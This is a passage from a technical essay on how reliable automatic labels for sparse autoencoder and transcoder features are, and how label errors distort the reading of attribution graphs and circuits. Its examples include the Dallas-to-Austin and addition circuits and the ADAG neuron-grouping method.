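| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

All three methods did worst on features whose activation is spread over many tokens. The last column, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call a ceiling, is only the best of three attempts, and their own script found labels that scored higher on average than Delphi's or the agent's. A feature's activation can also be spread over many tokens because the feature is abstract, as with the one for expressions of grief. If explainers or scorers are bad at abstraction, we would expect such features to score poorly even if they aren't faulty. Three of the four groups have only five features each, which is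 too few to tell whether the fault lies with the features or with the explainers and scorers.

The experts may also have written some bad labels. They labeled one feature as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label held up in manual tests but scored only 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, where chance is 50%. A scorer that couldn't apply the label should have scored near chance, so this one must have consistently matched the label to the non-activating snippets. Either it misread the label, or the label fits those snippets better.

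In another case, the experts' label for an output feature said that it anticipates a word related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label, which described the input, scored 85.5%. Detection tests where a feature fires, so it was reasonable for Delphi's label to score higher, even if the experts were right about what the feature does.

A useful test would be to have people who didn't write the labels apply both kinds to the same snippets. If they did well with the experts' labels, the scorer would be the problem, and if they did as badly as Claude Haiku, the labels would be. Until someone does this, the study gives good reason to distrust detection for choosing between a simple label and a qualified one, but only weak evidence about the quality of the features.

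### How much a score depends on the test

Van der Ben and colleagues studied a more basic problem, whether a feature's score stays the same when the pipeline changes. They used about 250 features each from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B and varied one part of the pipeline at a time. They tried four corpora, five random draws of ten snippets from a feature's top 100, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini) and three paraphrases of each label. They used Gemini Flash for all scoring. They also compared three types of autoencoder to see whether the type affected scores more than these other choices did.

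A variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The table gives these shares in percent, first for Pythia and then for Apertus, excluding variation from stable differences between features.

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 |
| Draw of snippets | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 |
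| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 |
| Type of autoencoder | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 |

The estimates are rough, and some figures in the paper's text differ from its table by up to nine points, but the type of autoencoder never accounts for more than 15%. If a researcher compares two autoencoders by their label scores on one corpus and one draw, the result may therefore reflect little besides the choice of test.

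To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Suppose the true scores of different features have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each feature's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 from test to test. The variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so the ICC is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Most of the difference between two features' scores would then be noise. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Their results, again for Pythia and Apertus, were:

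| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of snippets | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Low reliability across corpora can reflect a real difference, because a feature may be easier to describe in code than in Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two general collections of web text, and this explanation doesn't apply to variation between draws. One Pythia feature received nearly identical labels about algebraic equations in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

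The simulation figures for the draws may be misleading. The average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws in Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 in Apertus, and the same draws scored highest and lowest in both models. Independent random samples should have given nearly equal averages over more than 150 features, so some other part of the setup probably changed from draw to draw. The average detection scores hardly differed between draws, so this problem doesn't explain detection's low reliability.

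Small tests explain some of it. With ten activating and ten non-activating snippets, a single changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw. Paulo and colleagues use ten times as many snippets. If a test has reliability r and its noise comes only from sampling, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test n times as long:

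rₙ = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With n = 10, the detection figures would rise from 0.18 to 0.68 in Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 in Apertus. Longer tests would therefore help a great deal, but the figures might still not reach 0.75.

Rankings of features were also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features from each of two runs and measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For detection, the overlap between two draws in Pythia was 2.1 times the value expected by chance, or slightly less than one shared feature out of ten. In Apertus it was no higher than chance. Paraphrasing the labels, by contrast, left about nine of the ten features in place.

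Some of this instability may come from ties, since scores that move in steps of 0.05 will often be equal. Even so, the ten best-labelled features, which someone might pick to steer a model, would probably be almost entirely different from one run to another. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before relying on a ranking.

They state that they measured reliability, not validity. A test that always leaves out weak activations can give the same score every time and still be wrong about the label. The high reliability of detection across explainers is ambiguous for the same reason. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini read the same ten snippets, and the same model scored both sets of labels. If both explainers name the obvious token and miss the context, their scores will agree closely.

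Parkhamchuk and Payne take the correlation of 0.81 between the agent's scores and Delphi's as a sign that the two produce similar labels. The correlation could also arise because some features are easy for both to label, or because Claude Haiku has the same tendencies whichever label it is given.

### Close negatives and structured labels

Crude labels can pass tests on random snippets, so a natural remedy is to test them on close negatives, meaning text that almost activates the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for such text by similarity. This exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce overly broad labels and overlook polysemanticity.

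They also split each label into separate components and refined the labels with an iterative method that explores a tree of possible revisions. Both changes improved label quality. A label for the "so far" feature might, for example, have one component for "so far", one for "thus far" and one for "to date". A scorer could check these one at a time instead of working through a long sentence, which could make qualified labels easier to apply. The format could also give a second meaning its own component.

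Close negatives address a real blind spot because they lower a label's score when it covers text it shouldn't. They can't show that a label is too narrow, since that requires more varied activating examples. Any method that repeatedly revises labels will also favour those that score well on its own evaluation. If the same close negatives are used to guide the revisions and to compute the final score, a label may end up fitted to the test, much as the agent's labels were. Scoring the final label on new negatives, found in a different way, would be a better check.

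Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* how much the choice of negatives matters. They tested labels for 100 random features from each of eight models. One language model wrote the labels and another used them to predict where the features fire, and then the two swapped roles. Besides random negatives, they used harder ones, in which the feature doesn't fire but another with a similar decoder direction does.

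When a Qwen model wrote the labels, the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the eight models, fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with harder ones. When a Mistral model wrote them, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The harder test therefore removed 30% to 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing, along with the Qwen pairing's apparent lead.

Harder negatives can also change a study's conclusions. Delisle and Tan propose training autoencoders after removing the direction along which activations vary most. In GPT-2, with Mistral as the explainer, this raised the scores of the most important features from 0.665 to 0.715 when the negatives were random. With harder negatives, the improvement disappeared, and the score went from 0.629 to 0.619. When Qwen wrote the labels, the score still rose with harder negatives, from 0.411 to 0.633.

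These tests expose overly broad labels but do not correct them, because the explainer never saw the harder negatives. A label may also score poorly because of a flaw in its feature. For example, absorption could stop a feature from firing on "short" even though it fires on other words starting with S. "Short" could then count as a hard negative, and the sensible label "starts with S" would lose points. A low score on harder negatives is therefore a reason to check the feature as well as the label.

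Another approach is to try to disprove a particular claim about a feature. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that supposedly track reasoning. They insert tokens into other text and have a language model write counterexamples. If a few inserted words activate such a feature in text without reasoning, "reasoning" is the wrong label, even if it scores well on ordinary snippets.

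### Training on activations

*SAEExplainer* replaces the scorer's judgement with the feature's actual response. It trains a language model to write a label directly from a feature's vector. The model first learns from existing Neuronpedia labels, so it begins with whatever biases they have. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another language model writes texts that fit each candidate. The researchers run these texts through the original model and give each candidate e the score

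s(e) = the highest activation that any of its texts produces

The explainer is trained to prefer a high-scoring candidate explanation over a lower-scoring one. A second round repeats this training with candidates from the improved explainer.

The trained explainer had the highest generative accuracy on all six layers, two each from Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy measures whether texts written from a label activate the feature. The explainer's lead over the best alternative ranged from 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. Since the training rewarded nearly the same thing, this result alone doesn't show that the labels became better descriptions.

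The output test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is more independent, because training never rewarded labels for describing what a feature promotes. The trained explainer scored best in five of the six layers, by up to 8.3 points, so it seems to have learned something beyond what the reward measured.

The comparison also suggests that better explainers can make a real difference. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels from GPT-4o mini had a generative accuracy of 21.0%, compared with 40.0% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The similar detection and fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' study may have hidden such differences. The Claude labels may have done better partly because they gave the text-writing model more detail.

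The reward does remove one blind spot. A label that sounds plausible but never produces an activating text scores zero, regardless of any language model's judgement. But only the highest activation counts, so the reward measures little of the feature's other behaviour. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on "so far", 6 on "thus far" and 5 on "to date". The label "so far" scores 10, and so does a label that lists all three phrases. "Common expressions of time" also scores 10 if just one of its texts contains "so far".

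So the method could make explainers concentrate even more on the strongest activations. For a feature that fires on the programming language Dart, the method's label lists the language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text that combined most of these terms reached an activation of 135.5, while the feature's highest recorded activation was 80.6. The label is much better than Neuronpedia's, which is about web development. But a list of triggers that together push a feature beyond its usual range may not be a good description of the text on which it normally fires.

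The average activation over all the texts would be a better reward, because a broad label could no longer score well from one text that happened to activate the feature strongly. The average would still favour a label that names only the strongest trigger over a complete one, since adding "thus far" and "to date" to the label would lower it. To reward completeness, the training would also have to measure how many of the feature's natural activations a label covers, including weak ones, which would again require a scorer that can apply a complicated label correctly.

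## How label errors combine in a circuit

Researchers usually score labels one at a time, but people often read many of them together to find out how a model got from a question to its answer. One wrong label can change how a reader understands the labels around it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing finds which features led a model to a particular output and how they affected one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then run a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next token. For this step they freeze the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.

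The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from one feature to another has the strength

A = a × w

where a is the activation of the first feature and w is the weight connecting it to the second. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 has an edge of 2. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its value before the threshold that decides whether it fires.

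Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group features by hand into supernodes, whose members play a similar role on the prompt and share one label. Ameisen and colleagues call this process "inherently somewhat subjective".

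*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" supernode activated a "Texas" supernode, and a "capital" supernode activated one labelled "say a capital". Both routes led to a "say Austin" supernode. Direct edges also ran from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later found the same combination in Gemma 2 2B.

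### What researchers measure and what they interpret

Researchers can measure which features were active, at which layer and token, how strongly they fired and how much they affected one another. The labels and groups are interpretation. Without them, the Dallas graph would show only that some features activated others, which made "Austin" more likely. It would contain nothing about Texas or two-step reasoning.

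*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the edges in an attribution graph record how strongly one node influenced another, but not the functional relationship between them. If we describe an edge as "looking up the capital of Texas", we have inferred that step from the labels at its two ends.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes started from automatic labels, but they found human ones more reliable. Working by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, then sorts the labels into supernodes. Any blind spots in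 the labels will affect such an automatic account more directly than one written by hand.

### The argument for a predictable distortion

If labels have systematic errors, one can argue that circuits inherit them:

1. People understand a circuit through the labels on its nodes.
2. Label errors lean in particular directions, for instance towards tokens or towards a feature's strongest activations.
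3. Errors that lean the same way do not cancel when someone combines the labels.
4. The account of the circuit is therefore wrong in a predictable direction.

Label errors accumulate along a path even if they aren't biased in any direction. Suppose a hypothetical path has five labels, each with an independent 0.8 probability of being right. The probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

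A blind spot makes accuracy uneven. Suppose that labels for token-level features are right with a probability of 0.95 and those for abstract features with a probability of 0.4. A path with two token-level and three abstract features is then fully right with a probability of

0.95² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.06

Such a path would have 1.9 wrong labels on average, 1.8 of them on abstract features. Lindsey and colleagues found that abstract features are typically in the middle of a graph, between features for the words of the prompt and features that promote the answer. The labels would therefore be wrong most often at the intermediate steps, which most people trace a circuit to discover.

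Grouping features can correct label errors or make them worse. If five features share one meaning, they might be grouped into a supernode named after the majority of their labels. If each label independently has a 0.8 probability of being right, the majority has a 0.94 probability of being right. If each label's probability is 0.4, the majority's is 0.32, so the group's name is less reliable than a single label.

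That last figure applies only if the wrong labels all name the same token. Three correct labels are then needed to outnumber them, and the chance of getting at least three is 0.32. If every wrong label were different, two correct labels would be enough to form the largest group, and the chance of getting at least two is 0.66.

The labels in one graph are unlikely to be independent, since the same explainer usually writes them from the same kind of evidence. Shared errors make a fully correct path more likely but a majority vote less useful. In the extreme case, five labels with an accuracy of 0.8 would be either all right or all wrong. The chance that the whole path is right would then rise from 33% to 80%, while the chance that a majority of the labels are right would fall from 94% to 80%.

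The second premise is the weakest. Explainers sometimes name a token and miss the concept, but they also read concepts into strings of letters, as with "coff". The examples shown to the explainer also affect whether its labels are too narrow or too broad. We can predict the direction of the distortion only if we know how the labels were made.

### Where the blind spots enter the graph

A feature appears in a graph because it influenced the output, even if it fired far below its maximum. An activation of 0.5 with a weight of 8 gives an edge of 4, while an activation of 5 with a weight of 0.6 gives an edge of 3. But a feature's label usually describes its strong activations, and Ameisen and colleagues note that small activations are often polysemantic.

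For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The researchers kept it because they could see that it also responded to Jordan. An explainer given only the top examples would probably have labelled it "synergy", and anyone who grouped features by their labels would then have left it out of the supernode.

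An intermediate step can also be mislabeled as a token. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that looks like one for the word "is" on the Dallas prompt, where it fired only at that word, with a strength of 3.6. On related prompts it also fired on "as" and "the", and it reached about 63 on a "the" just before "capital". They conclude that the feature promotes "capital". It also fired before "Austin" and "seat of government", so "say a capital" might be an even better label.

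Ameisen and colleagues made a different mistake with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One feature fires when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Looking only at text examples, they thought it represented sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the examples. The next token is often the best clue to an output feature such as "say 8", but relying on it here made them miss a step. The model first represents the pair of final digits, then the final digit of the sum.

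The mathematics of transcoders shows why both steps are necessary. Before the threshold, a feature that reads directly from the two numbers has a value h that is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its values on both would be above the threshold. Its values on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too, and the feature would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. The researchers could discover their mistake because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most subjects have no such complete test, and the researchers expect labels to be much worse for, say, the many kinds of feature involved in refusing a request.

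Some labels hide the sign of a feature's effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that fires just before "Austin" but makes the model less likely to say it, possibly to regulate confidence. An explainer working from where the feature fires could easily label it "say Austin". Pruning can leave the feature in the circuit because the algorithm uses the absolute values of the edges. If someone then grouped it in a "say Austin" supernode with two features that do promote the word, all three would appear to promote "Austin", even if their edges were +3, +2 and −2.

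In graphs made of neurons, activations can be negative. An activation of −4 and a weight of −0.5 give an edge of +2, so a neuron can activate the next one through a negative activation that its label doesn't describe.

Dense features are likely to disappear from the account. Patel and colleagues tell their grouping model to leave out nearly all features that describe grammar or sentence structure. People also leave out many features. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features, while a human-annotated version on Neuronpedia has 21 in its supernodes. Those 21 carry about 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

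Omitting features is reasonable if they do the same thing on every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call these parts "boring". For example, some features only indicate that a prompt involves numbers, though the model still needs them. But a reader can't tell whether an omitted feature was boring or just hard to label. Birardi and Paulo's method keeps features that fire diffusely across a prompt. It names each one after the content word on which it fires most strongly, as in "(containing) related", but this may be no better than omitting the feature.

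### Edges do not depend on labels

A graph's edges come from activations and weights, so changing every label would not change them. This weakens the premise that people understand a circuit through its labels. Without reading the labels, we can see which words of the prompt mattered, how many steps a path has and whether several paths run in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues say that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure.

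Edges can also expose a bad label. If a feature labelled "synergy" strongly activates several basketball features, the label is probably incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues looked at connected features when they labelled the more abstract ones. Patel and colleagues' pipeline can't correct labels this way because it doesn't use the edges or each feature's layer and position.

The arrows in a simplified diagram do depend on labels, however, because each one combines the edges between the members of two supernodes. Suppose three Texas features have edges of 3, 2 and 1 to "say Austin". If the first is labeled "barbecue" and someone leaves it out of the Texas supernode, the total falls from 6 to 3, although none of the measured edges has changed. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) makes the related point that supernodes built from automatic descriptions inherit the faults of those descriptions.

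The edges are also measured on the transcoder's version of the computation, not on the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features across 20 prompts, the graph's values for one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, so the edges are a good guide but can be wrong.

Two newer methods rely less on the texts that activate a feature. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by their measured effects on inputs and outputs, though a language model still writes the labels. Friedman and Song edit a fact in the model, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and look for features whose role in the graph changes.

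### The prompt narrows a label and suggests an answer

Another objection is that a label only has to be right about what a feature does on the prompt in question. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph fires on text about law and government in Texas, but only the connection with Texas matters in a question about Dallas. Similarly, in a graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different forms and contexts, and only the word's first letter, D, mattered.

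This weakens the premise that errors are biased in the same direction, because context may reduce this shared bias before anyone combines the labels. If context lets a reader correct half of the wrong labels for abstract features, the accuracy of abstract labels rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The chance that all five labels on the path are right then rises from 0.06 to 0.31, and the chance that a majority of five abstract labels are right rises from 0.32 to 0.84. Context helps most when a label is too specific or includes irrelevant meanings. It helps less when the label omits the relevant meaning, as with "synergy".

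But the prompt can also lead people and language models to find the story they expect. Patel and colleagues give their grouping model the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens. They instruct it to produce a "cohesive attribution graph" in which each group seems connected to at least one other, and a final pass drops groups with no clear link to the reasoning or the predicted answer. The grouping model must take names from the feature descriptions, not the prompt. But the model that writes those descriptions is also given the prompt, and it has to include a specific name that recurs even in a minority of the texts, so it could easily label a feature for American places in general "Texas".

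Any capable language model can state that Dallas is in Texas without examining the features, so a supernode labeled "Texas" is weak evidence that the label came from them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that automated systems may reproduce published findings about circuits from memory or by informed guessing. The Dallas example is especially vulnerable to this because many papers discuss it.

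Selection may have a similar effect. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published examples from that quarter. A graph may seem more satisfying when its labels form a familiar story, whether or not they are right.

Still, graphs sometimes contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to choose the final word of a rhyming couplet only when it got there, but features for that word, "rabbit", were already active on the line break before the second line. The finding depended partly on the label, but the surprise was where the features were active, which whoever wrote the label could not have guessed from the prompt.

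### Interventions can refute a story

The most serious objection to the argument is that researchers can test an account by changing the model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running such tests. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

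These results weaken the premise that people understand a circuit through its labels, because the account also has to predict what happens when someone changes the model. It would be hard to explain why the experiments worked if the Texas features were about something unrelated to Texas.

Some interventions are weak tests. With attention frozen, an edge already measures the direct effect of one feature on another, so Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are nearly certain to confirm it. Testing whether the effect continues through later features to the output is more demanding. Ameisen and colleagues also usually change whole supernodes and choose the layers where the effect is largest, so one mislabelled feature in a supernode could go unnoticed.

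An intervention also can't distinguish between labels that make the same prediction. If someone had labelled the Texas supernode "southern states", the same swap would still have produced "Sacramento". The graph rules out "the word 'Texas'", because that word isn't in the prompt, but many other labels remain possible.

In the addition example, an intervention did contradict a simple explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it add 6 to itself and give a number ending in 2, but it answered 91.

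Tests of whole circuits can also mislead. A common test measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used this test to compare pairs of equal-sized circuits found by automatic methods. The test ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

Language models that explain circuits have particular trouble with testing. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents built on stronger models usually propose explanations that fit the evidence, but their test plans are often incomplete or their code fails. The paper recommends accepting a plausible explanation only after a causal test has succeeded, and keeping failed tests visible to human reviewers.

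The best test of a label is an input for which a rival label predicts a different response. For the feature in the addition circuit, one such input is 27 + 58. The sum ends in 5, but the numbers end in 7 and 8, so a feature for sums ending in 5 should fire and a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 should not.

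## What experiments on labelled circuits show

Patel and colleagues tried their automatic pipeline on two tasks whose circuits other researchers had traced by hand. The pipeline found the intermediate step in nearly every question about capital cities but almost never named a mechanism for addition.

### Capital cities

The pipeline uses GPT-5 mini to annotate graphs whose nodes are transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first labels every feature, then uses the labels to sort the 50 most influential ones into supernodes. It assigns the other features in batches of 50, mostly to existing supernodes, and finally merges, renames or drops supernodes. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

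The researchers wrote 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half about US states and half about countries. In the graphs for 97 of these prompts, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Two of the other three graphs contained relevant features that the pipeline had missed, and the third contained none.

Steering confirmed that these supernodes affected the model's answers. Setting a supernode's features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts that the model had originally got wrong.

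This doesn't prove that the names were right, and GPT-5 mini could have guessed some of them from the prompt. Repeating the test without the prompt would show how much the prompt helped.

Capital cities are also an easy case. The intermediate step is a proper noun, and the snippets that most strongly activate a Texas feature will usually contain the word "Texas". An explainer that tends to name tokens will therefore get this step right.

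### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In feature detection, a language model reads a description of a supernode and picks which one of ten feature labels belongs to it. In text detection, it picks which five of ten snippets activate the supernode's features.

The pipeline scored 93.4% on feature detection, compared with 66.6% for the human groups, but the test favours the pipeline because GPT-5 mini grouped features by their labels and the test checks whether the labels match. A person who grouped two features because of their edges would lose points.

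The wrong options also come from features left out of every group. People grouped about 34 features per graph and the pipeline about 208, so the features people left out probably included more that could have belonged in a group. When the pipeline was limited to the top 50 features, its score fell to 80.8%. On text detection, the full pipeline and the human groups scored nearly the same, at 83.2% and 81.8%.

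### The arithmetic test

The researchers then ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers. A language model sorted the names of the resulting supernodes into four categories:

| What the name describes | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surface token, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number to output | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
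| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The names in the two graphs shown in the paper include "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". None describes carrying, estimating the size of the sum or looking up a pair of digits.

Yet on 20 of these graphs, feature detection was 87% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. This could be because the labels are easy to tell apart by topic. Suppose a supernode called "plus sign" contains features that fire on "+". A language model can pick out its member from ten labels if the other nine concern punctuation or dates, whether or not the features help with the addition.

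The contrast supports Patel and colleagues' conclusion that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. Text detection scored 70%, lower than on the earlier graphs but well above the 50% expected from guessing.

It is less clear that the pipeline missed an existing mechanism, because Patel and colleagues didn't check by hand whether Gemma 2 2B has the two addition pathways that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One pathway is for the rough size of the sum and the other is for its last digit.

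In both printed graphs, Gemma is predicting only the first digit of the answer, the 5 of 519 for 114 + 405 and the 1 of 150 for 60 + 90. A pathway for the last digit might contribute little to that prediction, but one for the size of the sum should still matter.

### Labelling or grouping?

If Gemma does have such a mechanism, the pipeline could have lost it in two places. One is the labelling step. In ordinary text, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 might fire on dates, prices and tables. An explainer shown five snippets could easily label it "digits", and labels like "digits and currency" look like the result of this. Ameisen and colleagues at first misread a similar feature.

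The other is the grouping step, which can discard a good label. Besides excluding grammar and sentence structure, the grouping prompt rules out groups that describe token patterns, limits names to five words and favours everyday vocabulary. A label such as "a number ending in 6 followed by one ending in 9" could violate all these instructions. But GPT-5 mini can't have applied the rule about token patterns very strictly, since most of the surviving groups named surface tokens.

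Grouping features by label alone can also merge two that fire on digits, even if one responds to the input and the other represents an intermediate result.

One way to separate these causes would be to read the labels of the ungrouped features. If some of those labels described mechanisms, grouping would be at fault. Another way would be to run the same grouping prompt on labels that people had checked on a full set of sums. Patel and colleagues report neither test, so the experiment shows that the pipeline failed but not which step caused the failure.

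The same weakness could affect their search for unexpected circuits. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, based on its supernodes and a sample of labels. They reviewed ten graphs by hand and found two interesting.

In one of the two, the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" led to "Fork", and many active features had labels about rivers. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. The river features might instead promote "Fork" because it is common in river names. Either way, GPT-5.4 would probably have judged a graph uninteresting if its labels missed the mechanism, and nobody would have looked at it.

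### Neurons and transcoder features

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on graphs made of Gemma's neurons, using the same 100 capital-city prompts. They labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and, for each prompt, used the label that matched the sign of the neuron's activation.

GPT-5 mini put 21.6% of the neurons into supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode but the neuron graph did not. The researchers suggest that many neurons do not correspond to a clean concept.

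The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the neuron graphs had about 148 units each and the transcoder graphs about 45. The researchers made the neuron graphs larger so that similar numbers of units would end up in groups, on average 32 neurons and 27 features. If less influential units are also less relevant to the prompt, a larger graph will have a lower share of grouped units even when neurons and features are equally easy to label.

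Poor labels could also contribute, since GPT-5 mini would leave out a polysemantic neuron if its label named only a meaning irrelevant to the prompt.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

ADAG, the method of Arora and colleagues, groups neurons before any language model labels them. For each prompt and each neuron with activation m, it calculates two lists. One records how much each input token xᵢ contributed to the activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to the score yⱼ of each likely next token:

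inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

outputⱼ = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

The derivative ∂yⱼ/∂m is the rate at which the token's score changes with the activation m. Multiplying the derivative by m gives the right sign even for negative activations.

To compare two neurons, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, b. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two as

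s = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then b and s are both 0, whereas the ordinary average of a and b would be 0.45. A clustering algorithm averages these similarities over prompts and uses them to sort the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups.

With 64 groups, essentially no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when the researchers applied k-means to the same lists.

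ADAG avoids mistakenly putting a feature that suppresses "Austin" into a "say Austin" group. It also doesn't depend on short snippets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers.

After the neurons are grouped, one language model describes each group's input list and another describes its output list. Other models score the descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 shortens them to a label of one to three words. A bad label can't change which neurons are in a group, but it can still mislead a reader.

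On the capital-city task, several labels matched the effects of steering. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead.

Other labels were unreliable. The paper's tables label group 36 "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another. One input description begins with the meaningless word "mustacheardownloader", and another gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

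A second experiment used a prompt that gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. Without steering, 28% of replies were harmful. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its label suggests. But two other groups had the opposite effect to the one their labels suggest. Doubling "safety refusal trigger" raised the harmful share to 66%, and switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero.

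Each condition had only 50 replies, and doubling the "safety refusal trigger" group made 24% of replies in that condition incoherent, compared with 5% without steering. Still, someone who used these labels to try to make the model safer could easily have made it more dangerous.

### Addition with better evidence

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, dividing Llama's neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, the graph included groups labelled "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". These labels come much closer to describing a mechanism than "digits and currency" does.

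The different grouping method may not be the reason, because the study also used a larger model, neurons instead of transcoder features, and far more groups. Perhaps most importantly, the explainers read evidence from actual sums, so they were more likely to detect a pattern in the totals.

The labels were still incomplete. The group labelled "sums near 42" was also active for sums near 140. The graph for 18 + 24 contained groups labelled "first operand 86" and "sums near 185", and these labels don't explain what the groups were doing in this sum.

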